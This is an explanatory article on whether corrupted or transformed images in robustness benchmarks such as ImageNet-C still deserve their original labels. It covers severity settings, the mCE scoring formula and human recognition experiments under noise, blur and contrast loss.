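# Label preservation in image corruption and transformation benchmarks

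## What it means for an altered image to keep its label

Image classification is the task of assigning a picture to one category from a fixed list. Researchers have long measured progress on it with ImageNet, a collection of photographs from the photo site Flickr and from search engines. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the version that became the standard, which has 1,000 classes, about 1.2 million photographs for training a model, and 50,000 more, called the validation set, for testing one. No class is a subtype of another, and each photograph has exactly one label.

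A model's top-1 accuracy is the share of test images for which its first choice of class matches the label, and its top-1 error is the remaining share. A model whose first choice matches the label on 40,000 of the 50,000 validation images has a top-1 accuracy of 80% and a top-1 error of 20%. According to *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026), top-1 accuracy on this validation set is still the most widely reported number in visual recognition.

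Robustness benchmarks measure how far a classifier's accuracy falls when images are degraded by noise, blur, fog or heavy compression, or changed in other ways, such as a new style or background. The best known is ImageNet-C, which applies algorithmic corruptions to the ImageNet validation images at five numbered severity levels. Each corrupted image keeps the label of the original, so the benchmark did not require labeling a new set of degraded photographs.

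### The copied label

All these benchmarks share a recipe. Take a clean image x, meaning the original before any alteration, with its label y. Apply a transformation T at strength s to get the altered image T(x, s). Ask the model f for its answer, and count the answer as correct if

f(T(x, s)) = y.

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019), which introduced ImageNet-C, defines a model's corruption robustness as the probability that f(c(x)) = y, averaged over a set of corruptions c. Here f is the model, x is the clean image, and y is the clean image's label. The definition uses the same y however much c changes the image.

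Reusing the labels saves a lot of labour, since fifteen corruption types at five levels turn 50,000 labels into 3.75 million test items. The files are still in use. *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* (2026) takes four of its ten corruptions directly from them and their small-image counterpart.

*LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of six deliberately artificial distortions, states outright the assumption behind copying an image's label to its altered version: "P(X) changes, while P(Y|X) remains the same". P(X) describes which images appear and how often, and P(Y|X) is how probable each label is given the image. The images may therefore change in any way, provided that each one's label is as probable given the altered image as it was given the original.

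Label preservation can fail when an alteration removes the information needed to tell which label is right. Suppose a strong blur turns two photographs with different labels, x₁ and x₂, into the same brown smear, so that T(x₁, s) = T(x₂, s). A model must give the same answer for both, so it will get at least one wrong however good it is. Exact collisions like this are rare in practice, but two altered images that an observer cannot tell apart have the same effect for that observer.

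A tester who generates a new input also needs to know the correct output for it, which software engineers call the oracle problem. *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (Riccio and Tonella, 2022) observes that generation tools avoid this problem by starting from images with known labels and making small changes that are supposed to preserve those labels. *MNIST-C* (2019), a corruption benchmark for handwritten digits, makes it a design rule that the label a person perceives must not change, and its corruptions were each tuned to lower model accuracy while preserving the digit. Someone still has to look at a particular image to know whether it meets that rule.

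### How one photograph can fail in three ways

Imagine a photograph of a golden retriever on a lawn, with a tennis ball in front of its paws and the label "golden retriever".

Artificial fog can be so thick that it reduces a picture to a pale field with a slightly darker patch. People can then no longer give the intended answer, so the picture becomes an unreadable item. Hendrycks and Dietterich remark that fog often obscures an object's class more than a change of brightness does. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that steer a model's internal representation of images, leaves out severity level 5 of ImageNet-C because the degradation often hides the target object. This design decision does not show how many of the level 5 images people fail to read.

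If an image editor instead shortens and flattens the dog's coat until the animal is a Labrador retriever, the picture is still readable but its correct label has changed. Such a picture is an answer-changing item. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) builds these items on purpose. Its algorithm takes an image, such as a handwritten 8, finds the nearest training image of another class, say a 3, and aligns the two. It then divides the difference between them into clusters of pixels and adds some of those clusters to the 8. The attempt succeeds if more than 70% of human labellers agree on a label other than the original. A model that still answers "8" is wrong about the new picture but would be scored as correct under the copied label. Invalid labels can therefore raise a model's score as well as lower it.

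Riccio and Tonella found the same thing happening by accident. They ran five test-generation tools and asked 220 crowd workers what the resulting images showed, with two workers judging each image. For the house-number photographs, every tool started from the digit 5. The workers could usually read a digit in the results, but on average only 38% of the readable images still showed a 5. With one tool, Sinvad, 90% were readable and 9% kept their digit, so most of its images were convincing house numbers that showed the wrong digit. On ImageNet, where the class was "pizza" and each tool made only 20 images, at least 83% of the readable ones kept their label. The house-number results show that an image can be readable without keeping its label, but the 38% figure is a poor guide to ordinary corruptions, because the tools search for images on which the model's answer differs from the copied label,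 and changing the digit is an easy way to produce one.

The remaining failure exists before the image is altered. If the dog was actually a Labrador and the annotators mislabelled it, every fogged, blurred and compressed version has the same mistake, an inherited label error. *When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (2026) lists real cases from ImageNet, among them a digital watch labelled "stopwatch" and a warplane labelled "projectile". Labels can also be incomplete. "Tennis ball" is also an ImageNet class, but a model that names the ball on the lawn is marked wrong.

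Part of this comes from how ImageNet's makers collected the labels. They showed paid online workers batches of candidate photographs with the definition of a class, asked whether each photograph contained such an object, and added those with enough yes votes to the class. When Russakovsky and colleagues checked 1,500 test images by hand, they found five errors. But a yes vote does not rule out other labels. For *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026), annotators relabeled 625 of the classes, marking every ImageNet object they could find. About 40% of the images had several valid labels, and about 5% had none. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* shows that such errors carry over into the test sets that other researchers derive from ImageNet.

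"Invalid item" is the general term for a test item with any of these defects.

### Three standards of preservation

Label preservation means that the correct answer for the clean image is still correct for the altered image and can still be determined from it. The definition doesn't specify who must be able to determine it, and researchers have used different standards.

One standard is human recognition. In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) set requirements for machine vision in uses such as self-driving cars, based on the rule that a change that does not affect a person's decision should not affect the machine's either. They test how strong an alteration can get before people's recognition measurably drops, and call everything below that point the human-tolerated range. This range depends on the experiment, because participants saw each picture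 for a fifth of a second and might do better with more time. It also describes an average over many images, so a particular picture within it can still be unreadable.

Under a second standard, an altered image keeps its label if a trained model can still extract it, whether or not people can. The motive for this standard appears in *A Study and Comparison of Human and Deep Learning Recognition Performance* (2017), where Dodge and Karam asked whether networks do badly on distorted images because the information is gone or because the networks fail to use it. To find out, they compared networks with people. If people can recognize an image, the information must be present. Dodge and Karam suggest that images people also fail on may be inherently hard, but this inference is weaker because a model may pick up on patterns that people miss. Li and colleagues therefore tested for remaining signal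 directly. They fine-tuned a large model on more than 336,000 images with LAION-C's own distortions. Its accuracy on the hardest distortion, which covers the picture with patches of other images, rose from 24.6% to 67.4%, so much of the label information had survived. If a model fails to learn, however, that does not prove the information is gone. The signal also need not come from the object, since a lawn, for example, makes a dog more likely. Li and colleagues think their model probably relied on features that people would not use.

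The third standard is whether the label is true of the original scene. If a golden retriever stood in front of the camera, no later processing can change that. The scoring formula applies this standard in practice, since it copies y whatever T does to the picture. The standard is right for some purposes, such as when the operator of a car wants to know how often it misses pedestrians in fog, regardless of the cause. It is less suitable for judging how good a model is, because some of the measured error may be unavoidable for any model.

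The versions of the dog photograph fare differently under each:

| Altered image, label "golden retriever" | Do people still give the label? | Can a trained model extract it? | Is it true of the original scene? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golden retriever in light fog | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Golden retriever in fog that hides it | No | Possibly, after training on fog | Yes |
| Golden retriever edited into a Labrador | No, they answer "Labrador" | Only from traces such as the background | Yes |
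| Mislabelled Labrador in light fog | No | Only if the model has learned the same mistake | No |

The heavily fogged dog image keeps its label if we judge by the original scene, but may lose it if we judge by whether people can recognize the dog. The edited dog image shows a weakness in judging by the original scene, because it would keep a label that anyone looking at the picture would reject.

Copying the label y unchanged is only one option. Adaptive label smoothing, a training technique, makes the label less certain as the transformation gets stronger. *Combined Image Data Augmentations diminish the benefits of Adaptive Label Smoothing* (2025) bases the amount of smoothing on studies of human vision, another model's outputs or measures of image similarity. Its tests of corruption robustness, however, use the usual formula with the copied label.

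### Why the fineness of the classes matters

How much detail an altered image must retain to keep its label depends on how specific the label is. PASCAL VOC had a single class "dog". ImageNet has had 120 dog breeds since 2012, when its organisers replaced 90 other classes with breeds to test finer distinctions. A blur can remove the texture of a retriever's coat and the set of its ears but leave the outline of a dog. The blurred image is still a fair test item if the label is "dog", but not if the label is the breed, because the breed is no longer recognisable.

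Psychologists distinguish levels of naming, such as "animal", "dog" and "beagle". According to *A perceptual field test in object experts using gaze-contingent eye tracking*, most people confirm that a picture shows a dog faster than they confirm "animal" or "beagle", while specialists such as dog judges recognise things in their own field at a finer level. So whether people can still recognise what a blurred picture shows may depend on who is looking.

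Ashtiani, Kheradpisheh and colleagues (2017), in *Object Categorization in Finer Levels Relies More on Higher Spatial Frequencies*, tested how losing detail affects recognition. They filtered photographs of ducks, pigeons, cats, dogs and cars so that some versions kept only coarse structure, much as a blur does, and others only fine detail. Participants saw each picture for 12.5 milliseconds and chose between two answers. Coarse structure was enough for them to tell an animal from a car but not a bird from a cat or dog, and accuracy fell most when they had to tell ducks from pigeons. Two simple computer models showed the same pattern, which suggests that it comes from the information in the filtered pictures rather than from something peculiar to human vision.

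The finding holds more clearly for blur than for noise. When Ashtiani and colleagues added noise, accuracy fell at all three levels, but not significantly faster at the finer ones. *Task and Spatial Frequency Modulations of Object Processing* calls the behavioural evidence limited and mixed. In both of the earlier experiments it compares, removing fine detail made the finest distinctions harder. Their results differ on whether the middle level, such as "dog" or "bird", needs coarse structure just as much.

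Fine-grained classes also leave less room for loss, because people make mistakes on them even when the images are clean. Dodge and Karam used ten dog breeds from ImageNet, chosen because they are hard to tell apart. Participants had no time limit and could call up example photographs of each breed, yet they averaged 92.9% on clean images. Some of the errors may have come from the dataset, since the researchers did not remove mislabelled photographs or ones with several dogs. For a second experiment, reported in *Can the early human visual system compete with Deep Neural Networks?* (2017), Dodge and Karam deliberately picked easy classes such as butterfly, elephant and flamingo. People scored 99.3% on clean images after seeing each for a tenth of a second.

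People cannot comfortably choose among 1,000 classes, so experimenters simplify the task, which limits what the human evidence can establish about ImageNet-C. Li and colleagues merged 285 ImageNet classes into 16 broad ones and removed by hand any photograph that showed objects from two of them. Hu and colleagues asked only whether a picture contained a car. A finding that people can still see a car through a given fog does not show that they could tell a convertible from a sports car, and ImageNet-C's 1,000-class score depends on such distinctions.

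## How ImageNet-C sets its severity levels and computes its score

Hendrycks and Dietterich built ImageNet-C from 15 types of corruption in four groups. The noise group contains Gaussian, shot and impulse noise. Gaussian noise appears in poor light, shot noise comes from the discrete nature of light, and impulse noise is a coloured version of the black and white specks that bit errors can cause. The blur group contains defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom blur, which imitates a camera moving quickly towards an object. The weather group contains snow, frost, fog and changes in brightness. The digital group contains contrast changes, pixelation, JPEG compression and elastic transformation, which stretches or squeezes small regions of the image.

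ImageNet-C applies 15 types of corruption at five severity levels each, which gives 75 altered copies of the validation set. The corruption can still vary between pictures at the same level. Each foggy picture, for example, has its own randomly generated cloud. Researchers can use four more types (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation) to tune a model before the test. The paper discourages training on the 15 test corruptions because that would make a model look more robust than it is.

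### Stored files and smaller versions

Hendrycks and Dietterich saved the altered images as lightly compressed JPEG files, so a picture with Gaussian noise also has a little compression damage. JPEG saves space partly by discarding fine detail, and noise consists largely of fine detail. In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (2021), Mintun, Kirillov and Xie applied the corruptions in memory instead. They warn that skipping the JPEG step can change results, especially for corruptions with a lot of fine detail.

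The benchmark's instructions, copied in Ecosyste.ms' *Corruption and Perturbation Robustness*, tell researchers to use the stored files so that everyone tests on the same images, but not everyone does. The software library TensorFlow offers a re-creation that generates the images again with fixed random numbers, and a later version of it corrected the order of cropping and resizing and the file encoding. Two ImageNet-C scores may therefore come from slightly different images.

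ImageNet-C also has versions with smaller images. Tiny ImageNet-C has 200 classes and images 64 pixels wide. CIFAR-10-C has ten classes and images 32 pixels wide, and according to its download page, *CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-10-P* (2019), each corruption's file contains the 10,000 test images at all five levels. These versions take less compute to run, but they may be a poor substitute for the large one. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2018), an earlier draft of the ImageNet-C paper, reported that results on 32-pixel images did not predict robustness on larger ones. The 2019 paper does not repeat the remark.

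### What the settings do to a picture

The paper illustrates the levels with example pictures, while the numerical settings are in the public code. The Python library yamle includes an adapted copy of that code, with these settings for full-size images:

| Corruption and setting | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise: standard deviation, with pixel values from 0 to 1 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
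| Defocus blur: radius of the disk, in pixels | 3 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| Contrast: share of the original contrast kept | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 5% |
| JPEG compression: quality setting | 25 | 18 | 15 | 10 | 7 |

For Gaussian noise, the code adds a separate random number to each colour value of every pixel and clips the result to between 0 and 1. On the usual scale of 0 to 255, the typical change is about 20 at level 1, which looks like film grain, and about 97 at level 5. At level 5, a value in the middle of the scale has nearly a one in five chance of being clipped to 0 or 255, which practically never happens at level 1.

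Defocus blur replaces each pixel with an average over a disk around it. A disk of radius 3 covers 29 pixels, and the disk of radius 10 used at level 5 covers 317. ImageNet-C images are 224 pixels wide, so the level 5 disk spans almost a tenth of the width. Anything narrower, such as the eye of a dog that fills the frame, mostly blends into its surroundings. The contrast corruption pulls every pixel value towards the image's average colour. At level 5, it compresses a photograph that used the full range from 0 to 255 into a band about 13 steps wide. The photograph then looks almost uniform, although its outlines remain as small differences in pixel values.

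Raising the severity level sometimes changes the kind of distortion instead of adding more of it. Fog levels 3 and 4 add equally strong clouds that differ only in texture. Elastic transformation levels 1 and 2 warp the whole picture, moving reference points by up to 10% and 20% of its width respectively. Levels 3 to 5 move these points by at most 2% and instead jumble the picture locally.

The small-image versions use their own severity settings. Level 5 Gaussian noise in CIFAR-10-C, which has 32-pixel images, has a standard deviation of 0.10, between levels 1 and 2 of ImageNet-C. *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* tested classifiers that base their answers on a list of visual concepts, and the accuracy of one of them, DCBM, still fell from 94.8% on clean CIFAR-10 images to 40% at this noise level. This may be partly because an object in such a small image covers few pixels, which leaves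 little to average the noise over.

### Where the levels come from

The paper uses several severity levels because real corruptions vary in intensity. An appendix shows a frog under five strengths of impulse noise and describes the benchmark's corruptions as ranging "from negligible to pulverizing". Hendrycks and Dietterich give no rule for choosing the five settings and report no experiment in which people tried to recognise the altered images.

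Two remarks in the ImageNet-C paper bear on what people can see. According to the introduction, "Humans are also not confused by many forms of corruption", such as snow, blur and pixelation. The explanation of the scoring includes the comment that fog often obscures an object's class.

The two remarks are compatible, because the first concerns many kinds of corruption in general and the second concerns one kind at the strengths used in the benchmark. The first supports copying the original image's label: if people are not confused, the label still holds and an error is the model's fault. But according to the second, some corruptions hide what the label names. Hendrycks and Dietterich treat this as a difference in difficulty to be evened out in the score, and do not ask whether an image of a sufficiently obscured object should still count as a test item.

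The omission matters because the paper concludes that supposedly superhuman classifiers are "decidedly subhuman" without reporting a human score on ImageNet-C. It relies on earlier experiments, including Dodge and Karam's comparison of people and networks on noisy and blurred photographs of dogs. That comparison is good evidence that people cope better than the networks of 2017 with some noise and some blur, but it cannot validate level 5 of fog or frost, which Dodge and Karam did not test.

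### From error rates to one number

The score starts from top-1 error. Write E(f, c, s) for the error of model f on corruption c at severity level s. The corruption error, or CE, adds up the model's errors at the five levels and divides the sum by the corresponding sum for AlexNet, a network from 2012:

CE(f, c) = [E(f, c, 1) + … + E(f, c, 5)] ÷ [E(AlexNet, c, 1) + … + E(AlexNet, c, 5)]

The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of the 15 CE values. AlexNet has an mCE of 100% by definition, and lower values are better.

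The example below is ResNet-50, a later network that many robustness studies use as their starting point. The first, second and fourth columns of figures are from the paper. The third is AlexNet's error multiplied by the CE, with small adjustments for rounding.

| Corruption | AlexNet's average error | ResNet-50's CE | ResNet-50's average error | ResNet-50's relative CE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 88.6% | 80% | 71% | 104% |
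| Shot noise | 89.4% | 82% | 73% | 107% |
| Impulse noise | 92.3% | 83% | 77% | 107% |
| Defocus blur | 82.0% | 75% | 61% | 97% |
| Glass blur | 82.6% | 89% | 73% | 126% |
| Motion blur | 78.6% | 78% | 61% | 107% |
| Zoom blur | 79.8% | 80% | 64% | 110% |
| Snow | 86.7% | 78% | 68% | 101% |
| Frost | 82.7% | 75% | 62% | 97% |
| Fog | 81.9% | 66% | 54% | 79% |
| Brightness | 56.5% | 57% | 32% | 62% |
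| Contrast | 85.3% | 71% | 61% | 89% |
| Elastic transformation | 64.6% | 85% | 55% | 146% |
| Pixelation | 71.8% | 77% | 55% | 111% |
| JPEG compression | 60.7% | 77% | 47% | 132% |

The 15 rounded CE values average 76.9%, while the paper uses unrounded values and reports an mCE of 76.7%. The mCE measures ResNet-50's errors relative to AlexNet's, so it is not the percentage of corrupted images that ResNet-50 misclassifies. ResNet-50's average error is about 61%, compared with about 79% for AlexNet.

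Dividing by AlexNet's error also determines how much each corruption counts towards the mCE. One percentage point of error on brightness changes its CE by 1.8 points, because AlexNet's error there is only 56.5%, while one percentage point on impulse noise changes its CE by 1.1. A different baseline would still give a usable score, but it would weight the corruptions differently, and two models with similar scores could swap ranks. Hendrycks and Dietterich remark that "any baseline will do", even one that is always wrong, which would make the mCE a plain average of errors.

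Within one corruption, the severe levels, where unreadable items are most likely, contribute most to a model's CE because models make more errors there. *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* reports DCBM's errors on the ImageNet-C noise files as 46%, 55%, 70%, 85% and 95% from level 1 to level 5. Level 5 makes up 27% of their sum, and level 1 makes up 13%.

### Relative corruption error

A model that is better on clean images will usually also make fewer errors on corrupted ones, even if corruption hurts it just as much. To separate the two effects, Hendrycks and Dietterich define a relative CE, which uses the rise in error over the clean images:

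relative CE(f, c) = [sum over the five levels of (E(f, c, s) − E(f, clean))] ÷ [the same sum for AlexNet]

The paper's printed formula has no brackets around the difference, but only subtracting the clean error at every severity level reproduces the published figures. ResNet-50's clean error is 23.9% and AlexNet's is 43.5%. On Gaussian noise, ResNet-50's error rises by about 47 percentage points and AlexNet's by about 45, which gives the 104% in the table. On brightness, the rises are about 8 and 13 points, which gives 62%.

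ResNet-50's relative mCE, averaged over the 15 corruptions, is 105.0%, so it loses slightly more accuracy than AlexNet does when images are corrupted. VGG-11, which came out between the two, has an mCE of 93.5% and a relative mCE of 123.3%. The paper concludes from such figures that corruption robustness in itself barely changed from AlexNet to ResNet, and that most of the improvement in mCE came from better accuracy on clean images.

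A high relative CE can also reflect a corruption that no model could withstand. AlexNet classifies 56.5% of clean images correctly, so it can lose at most 56.5 percentage points of accuracy, whereas ResNet-50 can lose 76.1. If a corruption wiped out the picture completely, both networks would have to guess among 1,000 classes, and both would have an error of 99.9%. ResNet-50's CE would be 100%, which matches their equal performance, but its relative CE would be 135%, as though it were more fragile than AlexNet.

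### Why level 3 of fog is not level 3 of noise

Each corruption has its own scale of five severity settings. A blur radius of 6 pixels corresponds to a noise standard deviation of 0.18 only in that both are third in their lists in the code. The scales differ widely in difficulty for AlexNet, whose error rate averaged over all five levels ranges from 56.5% for brightness to 92.3% for impulse noise.

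The same severity level can have different effects even for closely related corruptions. *SwordBench* measured the accuracy of CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, and found a visible drop from level 3 on with Gaussian noise but only from level 4 on with shot noise.

*Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* offers a way to compare severity levels without relying on a model alone. It compares 500 clean photographs with their ImageNet-C versions using two standard similarity scores. Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), measured in decibels, is higher when the pixel-by-pixel differences are smaller, and each 10-decibel drop means the average squared difference is ten times larger. Structural similarity (SSIM) compares local patterns of light and dark and equals 1 for identical images. The model DCBM has 70% accuracy on clean images. At level 3, the four ImageNet-C corruptions in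 the study compare as follows.

| Level 3 of | PSNR | SSIM | DCBM's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 18.4 dB | 0.34 | 30% |
| Motion blur | 19.9 dB | 0.55 | 34% |
| Fog | 12.7 dB | 0.53 | 46% |
| JPEG compression | 27.4 dB | 0.81 | 49% |

The columns rank the corruptions differently. Fog changes the picture most by PSNR, yet DCBM performs better on it than on noise or blur. Fog lightens large areas, and PSNR counts every lightened pixel as a difference even where the object's outline remains clear.

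### Setting levels by similarity

Later benchmark makers have tried to choose severity levels less arbitrarily. *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* adds six corruptions that imitate faulty sensors, such as dead pixels and lost scan lines, which had no existing severity levels. The paper set the levels before testing any model. It required similarity to the clean image to fall from each level to the next and to stay within a range modelled on ImageNet-C. PSNR had to be near 25 dB at level 1. At level 5, PSNR had to be between 12 and 14 dB and SSIM between 0.30 and 0.40.

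The procedure matched the corruptions more closely on PSNR than on SSIM. At level 5, the six new corruptions have PSNR values between 11.4 and 12.8 dB, but their SSIM ranges from 0.14 for salt-and-pepper noise to 0.67 for masked patches. Masked patches leave the rest of the picture untouched, while salt-and-pepper noise disturbs the pattern everywhere, so no setting could have matched the two on both scores.

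The study says that equal levels are still not equally hard across corruption types, and that its new corruptions at level 5 are often harsher than those from ImageNet-C. Its accuracy figures suggest the problem is worse. At level 5, DCBM averages 33% on the six new corruptions, which should be harder, and only 18% on the four from ImageNet-C. JPEG compression at level 5 scores higher than Gaussian noise at level 1 on both similarity measures (24.7 vs. 24.5 dB and 0.71 vs. 0.58), so it should be the milder alteration, but DCBM classifies only 24% of the compressed images correctly, compared with 54% of the noisy ones.

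Similarity scores are useful for checking that each level of a corruption is stronger than the last, but they are a poor measure of whether the label still applies, because they count a changed pixel in the sky the same as one on a dog's face.

### Setting levels by a model's accuracy

Mintun and colleagues set their severity levels according to a model's errors. They wanted to know whether training methods that do well on ImageNet-C also help with corruptions of a different kind, and a fair comparison required a second set of corruptions about as difficult as those in ImageNet-C.

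They measured the difference between two corruptions by perceptual distance. For each corruption, they ran clean and altered images through a trained network, recorded how the values in its last hidden layer changed, and averaged the change over many images. Two corruptions are far apart if their average changes are very different. From 30 candidates, including sparkles, checkerboards and several patterned noises, they selected the ten furthest from ImageNet-C. They chose five strengths for each type so that a ResNet-50 with ordinary training would have about the same average error as on ImageNet-C. The average error was 57.7% on the new set and 58.1% on ImageNet-C.

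The match holds only for the average. The same ResNet-50 has an error of 32.4% on sparkles and 84.7% on concentric sine waves, so difficulty varies between types about as much as it does in ImageNet-C. A training method that adds patches of Gaussian noise cut the error to 49.3% on ImageNet-C but only to 56.6% on the new corruptions, barely better than ordinary training. Testing on ImageNet-C alone would not have shown this difference.

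Calibration by accuracy is a weak way to protect labels because a high error rate does not show whether the object is still visible. Mintun and colleagues describe their images as still interpretable by people, but matching a network's error cannot establish that, and a test with people would be needed.

### Scores in 2025 and 2026

For ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet, training on heavily modified images lowered the mCE from 76.7% to 53.6%, according to the leaderboard in Ecosyste.ms's copy of the project page. The project was last updated in 2022, and researchers have since turned to larger models trained on much more data. *DINOv2* (2023) lists ImageNet-C scores, where lower is better, of 61.4 for the image model MAE and 45.3 for OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP. In *Accessing Vision Foundation Models via ImageNet-1K* (2024), the large version of DINOv2 scores 31.4 and Proteus, a model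 trained to imitate DINOv2, scores 29.9. *DINOv3* (2025) reports that its model is the most robust to these corruptions among the image models it compares, each tested by training only a simple classifier on top.

Other models still do badly. *Prototype-Based Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports an average accuracy of 25.7% for CLIP over the 15 corruptions, with 55.0% on brightness and 13.0% on Gaussian noise. The paper's method, which adjusts the model during testing, raises the average to 26.3%. In *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild*, the accuracy of a simple classifier trained on CLIP's image features drops from 79.7% on clean images to an average of 56.7% over ten corruptions at level 3. Only four of those corruptions are from ImageNet-C, so the two papers' results are not directly comparable.

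*VLM-RobustBench* (2026) extends the scoring formula from image classification to vision-language models, which give text answers to questions about images. It uses 49 corruption types and a reference model other than AlexNet. Qwen3-VL-30B has the best mCE on MMBench, one of the benchmark's two question sets, at 62.9%. This score measures the model's errors relative to those of the new reference model, so it can't be compared with ResNet-50's 76.7%.

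## At which severity people stop recognising the object

Hendrycks and Dietterich chose ImageNet-C's severity levels without testing whether people could still recognise the objects. Several groups of vision researchers have used a standard experiment to test recognition under the same kinds of noise, blur and contrast loss. Their results give a rough idea of how much of ImageNet-C people can recognise.

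### How the experiment works

The experiment is a forced-choice task in which a person briefly sees an altered picture and must pick one category from a fixed list, guessing if unsure. *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues, 2017) describes a version that later studies adopted. A small square appears in the middle of the screen for 300 milliseconds to draw the participant's gaze. The picture follows for 200 milliseconds, and then a patch of random noise covers the same spot for another 200. The participant then has 1.5 seconds to click one of 16 category icons, such as a dog, a car or an oven. Trials without a click count as errors, but they made up only 1.2% of the total.

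The patch of noise is a mask that limits how much the visual system can keep processing the picture after it disappears. Some of that processing involves sending signals back from later stages to earlier ones. The networks in the comparison pass signals in one direction only, so the mask makes human processing as similar to theirs as an experiment can.

The researchers repeat this with many pictures at each strength of the alteration and plot the share of correct answers against strength. The curve is usually S-shaped, starting high, falling steeply and levelling off at chance, which is 6.25% with 16 categories. No participant sees the same photograph twice, since anyone who had seen the clean version could recognise the degraded one from memory.

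There are two common ways to read a threshold off the curve. Geirhos and colleagues use the strength at which accuracy is 50%, which they find by drawing a straight line between the two nearest measured points. Other researchers use the strength at which accuracy first drops measurably below its level on clean images, which marks the end of the range people tolerate. This first drop can occur at a much lower strength than the 50% point, and people still recognise many of the pictures at both.

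Lucky guesses also count as correct answers. If people recognise a share r of the pictures and guess evenly among k categories for the rest, their accuracy is

r + (1 − r) ÷ k.

If people guess at random among the categories when they don't recognise a picture, an accuracy of 50% means they recognised about 47% of the pictures with 16 categories and none with two.

### Human accuracy at each strength of noise

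For their noise experiment, Geirhos and colleagues converted photographs to greyscale, reduced their contrast to 30% and added a random number between −w and w to every pixel, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. Five students, including one of the paper's authors, each completed 1,280 trials. The researchers tested three networks dating from 2012 to 2014 on the same task.

| Noise width w | People | VGG-16 | GoogLeNet | AlexNet |
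|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.5% | 89.9% | 81.7% | 70.0% |
| 0.1 | 75.1% | 44.0% | 34.0% | 19.3% |
| 0.35 | 45.6% | about chance | about chance | about chance |
| 0.6 | 16.8% | about chance | about chance | about chance |

People recognise half of the pictures at a width a little below 0.35. At 0.35, AlexNet and GoogLeNet answered "bottle" for 92% and 86% of the pictures, whatever they showed. People still recognised over 40% of them, so missing information cannot explain all of the networks' errors.

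A rough conversion relates these widths to ImageNet-C's severity levels. Evenly distributed noise of width w has a standard deviation of about 0.58w, and its effect depends on its strength relative to the picture's contrast. At 30% contrast, a width of 0.1 is equivalent to a standard deviation of about 0.19 at full contrast, close to level 3 of ImageNet-C's Gaussian noise (0.18). A width of 0.2 is equivalent to about 0.38, which is level 5. On this estimate, level 3 lowers people's accuracy by about five percentage points, and level 5 lowers it to between 46% and 75%, still far above chance. The estimate does not account for ImageNet-C's colour pictures, its independent noise in each colour channel, or its larger share of clipped pixel values.

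In the contrast experiment, people scored over 90% at full contrast and fell to chance when only 1% of the contrast remained. ImageNet-C's lowest contrast setting keeps 5%. When three participants repeated the experiment with losslessly stored pictures instead of JPEGs, their accuracy rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points, mostly at low contrast. ImageNet-C's files are JPEGs, so compression may make its low-contrast pictures slightly harder to recognise.

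*Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018) extended the work to twelve alterations and 82,880 trials, with five or six participants in most experiments. The additions included blur, rotation, inverted colours and a filter that removes coarse structure. Three of the twelve were versions of the eidolon distortion, which displaces parts of the picture in a way meant to resemble peripheral vision.

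People and networks did about equally well on greyscale pictures and pictures with inverted colours. People had a small advantage at low contrast and a large one with noise, blur, rotation and eidolons. At one medium-strength eidolon setting in the 2017 data, people averaged 75.3% and the networks 38.3%.

These curves have since become a common reference. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021) reused twelve of the image sets to test newer models. It cropped the images to 224 pixels to suit the models, but many of the human participants had seen 256-pixel versions, which showed slightly more of each scene.

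### When networks train on the same distortion

The networks in these comparisons had been trained on clean photographs, while people have long experience of seeing in fog, in darkness and with poor eyesight. Geirhos and colleagues therefore trained new networks from scratch, each on one kind of distortion, and each far outperformed people on that distortion. A network trained on eight distortions at once also did well on all eight.

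The advantage did not carry over to new distortions. A network trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, was close to chance on the evenly distributed noise described above, and vice versa. Even networks trained on every distortion except one of these two noises scored 11% to 14% on the missing one, compared with above 70% for a network trained on that noise.

In an experiment with ten dog breeds, by contrast, Dodge and Karam fine-tuned three networks on noisy or blurred pictures, and the networks improved but still did much worse than people. This is possibly because the participants could look for as long as they liked, and they took about six seconds per clean picture. In a second experiment, eight people saw pictures of easy classes for a tenth of a second. The fine-tuned networks came close to people but still did worse at the strongest distortions.

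The amount of training data is a more likely explanation. Dodge and Karam had 250 training photographs in the first experiment and 200 in the second, while Geirhos and colleagues used about a fifth of ImageNet's training set. The finding that specialised networks beat people therefore seems to depend on plenty of training data. The human scores in that comparison come from people who saw each image for only 200 milliseconds.

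Dodge and Karam's procedure also inflated the scores of weak performers. To save time, they showed each picture first at its strongest distortion. If a participant named the breed correctly, they counted all the weaker versions as correct too. If not, they showed a weaker version later. Someone who guessed blindly among ten breeds would be right 10% of the time at the strongest of the five levels, but after five guesses would get credit for 41% of the pictures at the weakest. The networks went through the same procedure, so the comparison is fair, but the human accuracies at the weaker levels are probably somewhat too high.

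### Visual Information Fidelity and Δv

Hu and colleagues compare the strength of corruptions by measuring how much the picture itself has changed, using a score called Visual Information Fidelity (VIF). The corruption's setting doesn't provide a common scale, even within one type, because the same increase in brightness can make an object easier to see in a dark photograph but bleach out a bright one.

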